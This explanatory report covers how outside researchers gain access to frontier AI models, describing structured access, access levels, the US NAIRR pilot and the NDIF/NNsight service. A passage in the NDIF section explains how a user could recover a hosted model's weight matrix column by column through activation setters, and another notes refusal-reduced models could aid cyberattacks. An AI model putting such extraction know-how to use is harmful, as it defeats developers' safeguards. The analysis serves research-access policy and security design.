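# Institutions that broker researcher access to powerful AI models

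## What an access intermediary does and why one is wanted

An access intermediary is an institution that helps outside researchers get access to a company's artificial intelligence model so they can study it. It belongs to neither side and handles at least one of the steps needed for an experiment: checking who is requesting access, allocating limited access, running the model, protecting both sides' secrets, or taking responsibility for what happens. Universities, public agencies, research clouds and government laboratories already do some of this work, mostly without calling themselves intermediaries.

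The developer is the company or laboratory that trained and controls the model. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An outside researcher studies the model without working for the developer and chooses their own research question. An evaluator is also external but tests the model against set questions, often under a contract with the developer. Access terms that suit an evaluator with a fixed list of tests can be useless to a researcher who does not yet know what they are looking for.

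Above all, the developer controls the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has posted for anyone to download. A closed model stays on servers that the developer controls, and users reach it through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send queries automatically.

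With black-box access, a researcher can only send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, while white-box access also allows them to read or alter its internal computations. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Much of the research on how models work consists of reading these activations or changing them during processing. Researchers can do this without a copy of the weights if whoever runs the model gives them access to the activations.

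### The developer chooses who studies its product

The company that sells a closed model also decides who may examine it and how closely. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines how this affects research, using 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. The sample started with the output of five AI companies and research groups, then added papers that cited it. Of the 37 papers by industry researchers, 26 studied models built by the researchers' own organisation. Only one of the 18 academic papers did; ten used open-weight models, five used an API and two used a mix of access methods. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its outputs, relied on an API alone. Starting from company publications inflates industry's share of the sample, but it explains little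 of the difference in how the two groups accessed models.

The same authors interviewed twelve researchers. Seven, all academics, said model availability largely determined which projects they took on, and one described "entire projects" that a laboratory had passed over for lack of access. Unwritten papers do not appear in a literature review, so the interviews are better evidence of the lost research, although the group is small.

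Researchers who want to study powerful AI models need both permission and computing power. Open-weight models require no permission, but one interviewee could not use the largest ones because fine-tuning them (further training on chosen examples) was too expensive and complex. Another found that even plain API queries became expensive once an experiment needed statistically significant results. An institution can solve one of these problems without solving the other. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists third-party access to models and the provision of compute as separate unsolved problems.

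Permission to use the newest models has become harder to get. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to selected cybersecurity workers, and Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) notes that the published results for it came from Google itself. Governments may also control access, so an intermediary may persuade a developer and still not get access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays press reports, unconfirmed by either company, that the White House asked both in September to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them.

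Developers do give some outsiders access. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would assess its internal models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and can choose which staff the team speaks to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but some of the restrictions the article cites come from the announcements themselves. Even if the resulting work is good, a developer that picks its examiners cannot give the public much assurance that it would have admitted an unwelcome one.

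Companies also have good reasons to be cautious. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) write in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that nobody can recall weights once they have spread, but that tight restriction slows safety research and concentrates decisions in few hands. Bucknall and Trager warn that even without direct access to the weights, someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct them without great difficulty. A workable scheme therefore has to let researchers study a model's internals without letting them copy or reconstruct its weights.

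### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the idea behind most such schemes. It defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. Use controls are meant to stop people from doing harm with the system, while modification and reproduction controls are meant to stop them from getting round those limits by altering the system or building a copy.

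His argument is based on a model being both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Holding back part of the file works badly. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it in full. No partial release would have allowed only the good uses. If the model stays on a server, however, its keeper can choose who uses it, monitor what they do and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

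Shevlane sketches two arrangements for research. An outsider could send the developer a program that analyzes the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. Or the developer could give deeper access through the interface to trusted researchers who agree not to share anything that would help recreate the model. He leaves open how much detail either arrangement could safely reveal.

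Shevlane acknowledges the objection that structured access leaves the developer in charge. He replies that developers could hand decisions about access to other bodies, or governments could regulate those decisions. He also suggests a central repository for many developers' models. This reply is fair but incomplete. Structured access works equally well whoever controls it, but it does not by itself take control away from the developer. People want an intermediary to do that.

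Bucknall and Trager then asked what researchers would need from such an interface. They divide access into five kinds:

- sampling, which means sending prompts and collecting outputs, sometimes with the probability of each word;
- fine-tuning;
- inspecting the internals;
- modifying the internals;
- background information, such as the training data, the architecture and earlier versions of the model.

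A lack of information about a model can invalidate a study's conclusions. In one cited case, an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to a particular training method and learned after publication that the model had never been trained that way.

They recommend that developers build a "research API" that offers more information, output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models, and continued access to old versions so that others can repeat the work. They leave out inspecting and modifying internals because they consider internals sensitive and the methods that use them immature. They also suggest that a trusted independent organisation might sit between developers and researchers and enforce the terms of access, but warn that this could breach competition law, raise the cost of entering the field or entrench the leading firms.

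### A team with three requests

Suppose a university team wants to test whether a detector trained on a model's internals can recognise false statements. One researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed hoped for something similar, a "truthfulness network" that would show how truthful a model is without people having to run a million samples. The researcher admitted that the idea was far-fetched at the time.

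The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. In the simplest version, the team runs many statements through the model, labels each one true or false, and records the activations *h* at some layer. It then fits coefficients *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), a number between 0 and 1, is high for false statements and low for true ones. A good score on new statements is encouraging, but the probe may be detecting their topic or phrasing instead. To find out, the team has to intervene in the model.

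So the team makes three requests. Request (a) is for many queries to a version of the model that refuses less often, because the ordinary version declines many of the prompts that would draw out falsehoods on sensitive subjects. Request (b) is to read the model's activations to train the probe, and to alter them to test whether the pattern the probe found affects what the model writes. Request (c) is to fine-tune the model on the team's own examples so that it states particular falsehoods, and then to check whether the detector still catches them.

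The current vocabulary for such requests comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper places grey-box access, which covers fine-tuning on custom data and a limited view of the model's internals, between black-box and white-box access. It combines depth of access with information and time into three levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information.

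| Request | Depth of access | Level |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Many queries, refusals turned down | Black-box | AL1 |
| (b) Reading and altering activations | White-box | AL3 |
| (c) Fine-tuning on the team's own data | Grey-box | AL2 |

Request (c) would become white-box and move up to AL3 if the team wanted to write its own loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. Request (b) is harder to place because Charnock and colleagues count a limited view of activations as grey-box in their general overview but leave it off their list of what AL2 provides. A developer that promised AL2 could therefore withhold all activations and still claim to have kept its promise.

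The levels measure how far someone can see into a model, not how much harm they could do with it. Access to a version without refusals is classed as AL1, but Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. Request (a) may therefore call for the most careful check on who is asking, even though it is the shallowest of the three.

They wrote for evaluators working under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the timetable reflects this. The code treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Even the full 20 days would be short for a university project that trains a probe, finds a flaw and starts again.

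Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 within reach for the leading companies now, which improves the prospects for requests (a) and (c). But in January 2026 they wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. OpenAI's November arrangement with Goodfire, an interpretability company, may change that. The arrangement provides for "deep access" to internal models, though Mother Jones complains that the phrase is left unexplained. If this access includes activations, request (b) will have a precedent, but with an assessor chosen by OpenAI.

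### Five functions

An intermediary could help this team in five ways, and most real institutions offer only one or two of them.

Someone has to check that a research team is what it claims to be and that its project needs a model without refusals, and an access intermediary could do this vetting. Bucknall and Trager concede that vetting raises awkward questions about who belongs in which tier of trust and what counts as research. An intermediary that serves several developers could settle these questions once, so that teams don't have to apply to each company separately.

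An intermediary could allocate scarce access, since a trustworthy team may still be unable to pay for queries or processors. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten public routes by which academics obtain AI models or computing power. Developers run six, a public agency runs one, and universities or a consortium run the other three. The four that developers don't run give out credits or computing time. That would help pay for request (a), but credits for an ordinary commercial API do not reduce a model's refusals, let alone expose its activations.

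An intermediary can go further and host the model, running it on machines the intermediary controls. Hosting is already routine for open-weight models. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes scientific computing software that sends a researcher's prompts first to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on two research clouds, the National Research Platform and Jetstream2, and uses commercial providers only as a fallback. Hosting matters most for request (b), because whoever runs the model decides whether anyone can see its activations. For a closed model, the developer would first have to give the intermediary a copy of the weights.

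Securing the exchange protects both sides. The developer doesn't want its weights to leak. The team needs to keep its test statements private, because a developer that saw them in advance could train the model on them and spoil the test. Contracts and supervised sessions offer some protection, and specialised hardware may offer more.

The function that institutions most easily neglect is accountability, which means establishing who is liable if a student leaks a result or misuses the model, and who gives the team a decision when its request stalls. Lavinda had an AI model code the terms of the ten routes in two separate passes. It found no statement of liability in five routes on one pass and in seven on the other, and the disagreement suggests that the wording is vague. Lavinda had also been awarded a 25-seat workspace and, as her university's policy required, asked the university whether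 supervised students could use it. Eighteen days later she had received only an automated ticket number. This is a single case, and the university may have been working on a reply, but the developer could already count the 25 seats as access granted.

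## Allocating donated model access: the US National AI Research Resource

The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the only one of the ten routes Lavinda examined that belongs to a public agency. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has led the pilot since January 2024. NSF gathers computing time, data, software and model access from federal agencies, companies and charities, and awards them free to American researchers and teachers. Of the five functions an intermediary can perform, NAIRR mainly performs allocation.

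The idea came from Congress, which in 2020 called for a task force to study whether such a resource was feasible. The task force recommended building it in phases, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot within 90 days. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* reports that NSF described it as a two-year "proof of concept" with contributions from 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners. President Trump later revoked Biden's order, but the pilot continued, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors.

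### From proposal to first query

Suppose the university team with the detector for false statements applies to NAIRR. Everyone who uses the award must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, so a co-author at a foreign university could not run the experiments. Citizenship matters for only a few resources. Universities, non-profits and public agencies qualify. The May 2024 call, reproduced in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, also admitted start-ups and small businesses with federal grants.

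The team writes a request of at most three pages. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, divide it into the scientific goal, an estimate of the resources needed, the support the team will want and the team's experience. They stress that it is a request for resources, not a grant proposal, and that a team should send it only when ready to start work immediately. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide for staff at one university, can mislead applicants because it gives the length as five to ten pages, and NAIRR lists failure to follow the format as a common mistake.

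Applicants also have to show their arithmetic. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, hold up as "excellent" a request for credits to use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The applicants ran a public data portal and expected to need 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At the prices they quoted, $5 per million tokens in and $15 per million out, the monthly cost is

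50 × $5 + 75 × $15 = $1,375.

The slide, from a lesson on showing your working, lists $1,335 and a request for $16,000 over the year. The error makes little difference. At those prices, $16,000 would buy the detector team about 2.9 million exchanges of 200 tokens in and 300 out, enough to meet the complaint Bucknall and Trager heard about the cost of API queries.

Reviewers assess proposals in roughly monthly rounds, with a soft deadline on the 15th, and at least two of them read each proposal. They consider how well the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether it is ready and technically feasible, whether it needs the resources NAIRR offers, whether the team has the necessary expertise, and whether the resource estimate is sound. None of these criteria concerns misuse. That is reasonable for computing time and ordinary API credits, since the developer has already decided to sell the same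 access to the public. If NAIRR offered a model modified to refuse fewer requests, somebody would also need to assess what a dishonest applicant could do with it.

The NAIRR Pilot's focus areas have changed since its first call in early 2024, which gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and named testing, interpretability and resistance to adversarial attacks among its aims. The current list opens with methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust", and the word "safety" no longer appears. A proposal for a detector of false statements would still fit under interpretability, but it would now compete with proposals for automated laboratories and simulations.

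If the reviewers approve a project, a committee with a representative from every resource provider decides which resource it gets. The committee may change the amount or substitute a different resource. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposal from the private partners. Teams that want a developer's credits don't have this option, so a company could learn before a study begins that someone plans to examine its model for falsehoods.

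Dahan and colleagues allow up to three months for the notice of an award and another one to three weeks for onboarding, when the team and the provider set up access. The first query could therefore come almost four months after the proposal. The 2024 call set a faster target, with an outcome by the end of the month for proposals sent by the 15th. Cloud credits involve another party, because the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that its CloudBank service would manage the credits from Amazon and Microsoft (SDSC, 2024). The published steps don't include approval by the team's own university, which may be required before anyone uses the tool.

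After that the team has 12 months, twice what the first call allowed. It must publish its results openly and send progress reports and a final report. NAIRR posts the project's title, abstract and allocated resources on its website. Teams with smaller needs can instead ask for a start-up award, which covers one resource for up to three months and takes about two weeks to review. A start-up award might be better for a team that first wants to find out how often a model refuses its prompts.

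### What developers pledged and what arrived

NSF publishes a list of what its partners committed to the pilot. The model developers' contributions range from cash-like credits to promises of collaboration:

| Developer | Pledge to the pilot | In the January 2026 catalogue? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts; up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and universities and minority-serving institutions | Yes |
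| Anthropic | API access to Claude for 10 researchers on climate-related projects | Yes |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, with access to leading models, including OpenAI's | Yes |
| Meta | Collaboration with researchers who study its open-weight Llama models | No separate entry |
| Google | Notebook licences, data tools, and partnership on competitions and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | Google Cloud, on pause |

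Google pledged no credits for its own language models. The detector team's project fits OpenAI's main pledge but not Anthropic's original terms, which covered only climate projects. This is one way donors influence what researchers study. The sums are also modest. If every award were the size of the sample request, OpenAI's $1 million would cover about 62.

Microsoft's pledge is twenty times as large as OpenAI's and may matter more for access to OpenAI's models, though the credits also pay for ordinary processors and storage. Microsoft lets award holders use the Azure OpenAI Service and a catalogue of over a thousand models, except those that require a purchase through its Azure Marketplace.

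It is hard to tell how much of the donated access reached researchers. NSF's list records commitments but not the credits delivered or spent, and its announcements count projects and students. NAIRR's website shows which resources each project received, so someone could count the awards of OpenAI or Anthropic credits, but that count would include teams that never used theirs.

Early demand exceeded supply. When NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects in May 2024, NSF's director said that reviewers had looked favourably on 50 but that there were not yet enough resources for them all, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The shortage was of computing, however. SDSC's announcement places the contributions of OpenAI and Anthropic in the second round, which also opened in May 2024, so the first-round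 figures don't show whether the developers' credits ran short.

The catalogue that Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026 still lists Anthropic and OpenAI under "Inference/Model Services", beside Groq and SambaNova, which run models on their own specialised chips. UCR Research Computing's guide, updated the next month, also lists API credits for both developers. Amazon's and Google's clouds and NVIDIA's DGX Cloud appear under "On Pause", as they did in September 2025. NVIDIA had pledged $24 million worth of computing on DGX Cloud, more than Microsoft's whole contribution. The slides give no reason for the pause. The partners may have given all they promised, since under the 2024 call resources could leave the catalogue once projects had claimed them, or they may have held back the rest. Either way, a donated resource that applicants can request one year may be gone the next.

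### What the credits can buy

Antypas's (2024) slides, *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*, list "API access to closed models" separately from open models. According to NSF's brochure *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, open models are available directly through the portal, while API access to certain models requires an application. A successful application spares a team the cost of API access but provides the same kind of access that paying customers have.

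For a closed model this is black-box access, or AL1 in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues. It meets half of request (a), because the team gets its many queries but only to the ordinary version of the model, with its refusals in place. It does not meet request (b), because credits do not give access to a model's activations. It mostly does not meet request (c) either. Some developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, and credits might pay for it where the provider agrees, but the developer would still choose which models the team could train and which examples to accept. None of the pledges from OpenAI or Anthropic includes fine-tuning.

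If the team gives up on closed models, it can use hardware such as DeltaAI, a federal NAIRR machine at the University of Illinois with 456 NVIDIA H100 processors. There it can load an open-weight model, record and alter its activations, and train it on any falsehoods the team chooses, all without asking the developer. This kind of access is closer to what most NAIRR projects seem to need. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes an award of 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, to train AI on interactions between proteins. Supplying the processors he needed required no negotiation with a model developer.

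A detector that works on an open-weight model may fail on a closed one, and the team would have no way to find out. The team would also have to set up and run the open-weight model, which the National Deep Inference Fabric does for its users.

A developer that wanted to offer activations from a closed model through NAIRR could probably use the Deep Partnerships track, in which companies work closely with a few selected projects on terms that vary by partner. But the track depends on what each company chooses to offer and when. Microsoft has closed its call for proposals and tells researchers to watch for further chances to apply for Azure credits. NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, is meant to protect sensitive data, such as health records, while researchers analyse them, and it has no remit to hold a developer's weights.

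### A permanent operator, and a bill still in Congress

On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF is funding the center with a $35 million award over five years. By NSF's count, the pilot had by then supported over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) gives a figure of about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. The figures measure different things, and neither shows how many projects used a closed model.

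The center will coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply resources, run a single national portal, train and support users, and move what worked in the pilot into the permanent service. It will also set up a user forum and identify what stops researchers from making full use of AI. Maytal Dahan, who presented the January guidance on applications, is one of the center's leaders.

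The center's announced remit does not include negotiating deeper access to closed models. It lists "AI models" among the things to integrate, along with data and software. If many users requested activations in a user forum, the center might move toward negotiating for them, but it could only pass the requests on, since developers would still decide what to donate. The more immediate question is who benefits from the current service. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) notes that the center is still defining how the permanent resource will work, and asks whether it will reach researchers at institutions with fewer resources and whether they will know how to use it.

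Congress has been considering the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR by statute. Representatives Obernolte and Beyer introduced the House version, H.R.2385, in March 2025, and Senators Heinrich, Young, Rounds and Booker reintroduced the Senate version, S.4441, in the spring of 2026. Congress had passed neither when FedScoop reported on the Senate bill. NSF later announced the Operations Center as its own investment and did not mention a new law.

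FedScoop lists "structured access to AI models" among the resources that the bill would have NAIRR offer. Shevlane's definition of structured access is broad enough to include an ordinary API with terms of use. If the final law adopted that meaning, NSF could satisfy it with the credits it hands out now. The bill's sponsors also appear to expect the resources to be donated voluntarily. *Two Years In*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that is itself a NAIRR partner, notes that the 2025 version added a provision letting the programme accept donations from companies and federal agencies. That provision would not require any developer to give access to a model's internals.

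### After the award

Once a team has its award, its university may still have to approve the use. Lavinda calls the gap between award and approval the "authorization gap". Her September 2026 study began with 15 published routes to AI models or computing, all captured on 19 September. She dropped two general cloud-credit schemes whose pages did not explicitly mention AI and three other routes whose deadlines had passed, which left ten. An AI model coded the routes in two passes, each covering ten questions, such as who may apply and how long access lasts.

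Both passes found three hidden demands on the applicant's institution across all ten routes, fewer than Lavinda expected. The documents for nine of the routes stated who could apply, but they gave much less detail about what happens next. Six routes had no stated duration for the access, and seven had no measure of use or results. In eight or nine, depending on the pass, the terms did not clearly show that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by the institution.

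That last figure is the one closest to the gap itself, and it is also among the weakest. Lavinda reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two codings agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the codings agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two passes put five of the ten routes in the same category, and about three would have matched by chance. This gives κ = (0.50 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.28. The totals of eight and nine also include definite, possible and unclear problems. Only one route counted as a definite problem, and only in one pass.

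The two passes agreed perfectly on duration, but both were wrong about NAIRR. They recorded no stated duration, although the 2024 call and the current guidance both give 12 months. The study's source for NAIRR was NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*, a notice from early 2024 that still advertises deadlines in March of that year. Correcting the error reduces the number of routes with no stated duration from six to five. NAIRR also requires progress reports and a final report, so it is doubtful that it belongs among the seven routes without a measure of use or results. Agreement between the passes could not show that the page was out of date, but a second human researcher who knew the scheme might have caught the mistake.

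The other half of the study is Lavinda's request about her 25-seat workspace, which she had limited to published literature, public datasets and other unrestricted material. She had no answer after 18 days, and still had none when she published. But the workspace came from a developer's plan for scientists, not from NAIRR. She chose the case because she was experiencing it herself, and her own report is the only source for the date of the request. Lavinda says the case demonstrates a mechanism, not how often it operates. It shows that a researcher can follow the published policy and still get stuck, but it can't be used to estimate how many NAIRR awards end that way.

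NAIRR requires applicants to be ready to start at once, which may spare some of them the wait, or may just move it to before the application, where NAIRR's figures don't capture it. Lavinda proposes that access schemes record how many awards lead to real use, how long that takes, whether the institution has cleared the work and whether the project is still running after, say, 90 days. NAIRR's award holders already have to write reports, so the Operations Center could add these questions with little extra work. It could also ask how many of the donated credits each team had spent, to measure how much of what developers pledged was used.

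## Running experiments inside a shared model: the National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service that keeps large open-weight models running and lets researchers read and change the models' internals over the internet. According to NDIF, a team led by the computer scientist David Bau at Northeastern University in Boston develops it with an NSF grant. It runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Of the five functions of an intermediary, NDIF mainly performs hosting.

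Running experiments inside a shared model saves researchers a lot of work. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the system, points out that running a model with 530 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) takes a terabyte of memory on graphics processors, or GPUs. No single GPU has that much. Without NDIF, a researcher would have to split the model across many GPUs and rewrite the experiment to suit the split.

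### From a few lines of code to a result

The researcher starts with NNsight, an open-source Python library that extends PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. NNsight first builds a skeleton of the model on the researcher's own computer. The skeleton has the names of the model's parts and the shapes of its data but none of its weights, so it fits easily on a laptop. The researcher then writes ordinary PyTorch operations inside a block of code that traces the model on a prompt. These operations act on internal values that have not been computed yet. For example, they might double the output of layer 20 and put it back. Adding `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF.

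In the design that the 2024 paper describes, NNsight records these operations in an intervention graph, which shows which operation needs which value, instead of running them immediately. It can also test the operations on dummy data that have the right shapes but no contents, which catches many mistakes before anything leaves the laptop. When the block ends, NNsight converts the graph to JSON, a text format, and sends it to NDIF, which passes it to the machine where the model is already loaded. If the model spans several GPUs, each one receives the whole graph, and the system gathers the pieces of a value whenever an operation needs all of it.

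The server then runs the prompt through the model, carrying out each of the researcher's operations at its place between the model's own steps. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this interleaving. At the end, the server returns only the values the researcher marked with `.save()` and discards the rest.

Without that last step, the downloads would be much larger. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers for every token. If the team with the detector for false statements ran 10,000 statements of 20 tokens and saved every layer's output for every token, at two bytes per number, it would have to download about 52 gigabytes. The output of one layer at the last token of each statement comes to about 82 megabytes, and the team could train its probe on that with a laptop.

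### Getters, setters and the rule against loops

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define a model as a computation graph, C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A is the set of operations, and E is the set of arrows between them. An arrow runs from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to the value it produces. The graph is acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the same point.

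Each edit that a researcher makes is a small graph of its own, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two kinds of arrow join it to the model:

- A getter runs from a value in the model to an operation in the edit (G ⊆ V × A′), so that the edit can read the value.
- A setter runs from a value in the edit to an operation in the model (S ⊆ V′ × A), so that the model computes with the researcher's value in place of its own.

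The combined graph has to be acyclic too. For a getter (v, a′) and a setter (v′, a), the rule forbids any path from a to v or from v′ to a′. For example, an edit can't use the output of layer 20 to set the input of layer 10, because layer 20's output depends on layer 10's input and each would have to be computed before the other. An edit that reads layer 10 to set layer 20 creates no cycle. The rule only makes sense within a single edit, because researchers often change an early layer and then read a later one to see the effect.

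The paper's main example does this with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Near the end of layer 16 (counting from zero), an operation called `down_proj` multiplies a list of activations, one per neuron, by a matrix. The line `mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10` sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token of the prompt. In the graph, a getter reads the list before it enters `down_proj`, an operation in the edit overwrites the three entries, and a setter puts the altered list back. The later layers then compute with the result.

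Another line saves the model's output, and the researcher's own computer picks the highest-scoring next word. With the three neurons turned up, the model produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The same intervention takes six lines in plain PyTorch and three in NNsight. The example illustrates the syntax, and a single prompt can't establish that these neurons are related to falsehood in general. But the detector team needs this kind of operation for request (b), to strengthen or weaken the pattern its probe found.

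NNsight also covers request (c), at least for open-weight models. The paper includes sample code that trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. NDIF creates the adapter on the server, trains it on 100 copies of a near-blank prompt with the answer "Paris", and sends it back. The detector team could replace "Paris" with its chosen falsehoods and write its own loss function.

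NNsight's November 2026 release keeps the kind of code block and the switch for remote execution described in the paper, but the library no longer works by recording a graph. According to NNsight's guide for AI agents, the library now extracts the researcher's code, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value that the model has not yet produced. This lets researchers use ordinary "if" statements on real numbers. The rule against loops has been replaced by a requirement that code read values in the order the model produces them. Code that reads the output of layer 5 and then of layer 2 gets stuck, because layer 2 has already run.

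### Sharing one copy of the model

NDIF can offer large models for free partly because its users share them. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, also lets researchers work on a model's internals on a remote cluster, but its users can run any code they like. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this unsafe on a shared model, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy. In their design for NDIF, a user's edits last only for that user's request and don't affect other users. Users cannot open the stored parameters directly. They also need the developer's permission to download the model's skeleton from Hugging Face, a website where developers post open models, so a developer that restricts access there restricts it on NDIF too.

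NNsight now runs the user's own code, which seems to bring back the problem with Garçon. NDIF's technical documentation has a section on a whitelist of Python modules for remote jobs, presumably to contain that problem.

None of this would stop a determined user from copying the weights. `down_proj` multiplies its input by a matrix, so if a user sets the input to a 1 followed by zeros, the output is the first column of the matrix. Moving the 1 to each position in turn would recover all 14,336 columns of the matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, using only getters and setters. Nobody needs to do this for a model that anyone can download, but if a service like NDIF hosted a closed model, someone would have to limit what users can write and save. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say it is technically feasible for companies to adopt their system and keep model weights secret. That may be right, but a developer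 would need protection from users, and the safeguards they describe mostly protect users from one another.

The more ordinary drawback of sharing is waiting. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, users shared a loaded model but had to take turns. The test simulated between 1 and 100 simultaneous users of Llama-3.1-8B on a single GPU, each requesting the output of one random layer on a prompt of up to 24 tokens. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, and waits became less predictable. Real experiments are often much heavier than these requests. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service built on the same architecture that also handles requests in the order they arrive. In such a queue, one person's long training session can hold up a dozen people who each want a single activation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to let the model process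 several users' requests in the same pass, which would help with short jobs.

### Quick to start, slower to run

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also timed NDIF against an ordinary supercomputer job, in which the researcher has exclusive use of a machine and must load the model onto it. They presented these 2024 results at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025.

The test task was activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. In the paper's example, a researcher gives the model two unfinished sentences, one about which city the Colosseum is in and one about which city the Louvre is in. Copying a single activation at layer 5 from the Colosseum sentence into the Louvre sentence makes the model place the Louvre in Rome. The timed version used a batch of 32 sentences from a standard dataset, and the supercomputer job ran on a machine with four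 NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

| Model | Set-up, own machine | Set-up, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 1.24 s | 0.41 s | 0.07 s | 0.63 s |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.70 s | 0.42 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.99 s | 0.52 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.62 s | 0.70 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

NDIF started faster in every case because it had already loaded the model, but it took longer to do the patching because the request and the results had to travel over a network. The paper claims that remote execution improves runtime for models with about 3 billion parameters or more, but its figures support this only if set-up time counts as part of the run.

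For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, NDIF saves about 42.9 seconds at the start and loses about 0.38 seconds on each batch. A researcher with a private machine would therefore come out ahead after

42.9 / 0.38 ≈ 113 batches,

which is not many for a serious experiment. But that researcher has four H100s. The test also leaves out the days a job may wait for a place on a supercomputer, as well as the queue at NDIF. Saving 43 seconds isn't much of a reason to use a shared service. The stronger reason is that many researchers have no such machine, or don't want to spend weeks learning how to run a huge model on it.

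NDIF does better in a comparison with Petals, an open-source system in which volunteers' computers each hold some of a model's layers and pass the work along. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set up private copies of both systems on the same server with one GPU, over a network that carried about 60 megabytes per second. The two were about equally fast at plain text generation. NDIF was much faster at activation patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer to be changed and then receive them back, whereas NDIF changes them on the server. The test did not reproduce the scattered network of volunteers that Petals was built for, but sending activations back and forth would probably slow Petals even more over home connections.

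### What NDIF hosts, and for whom

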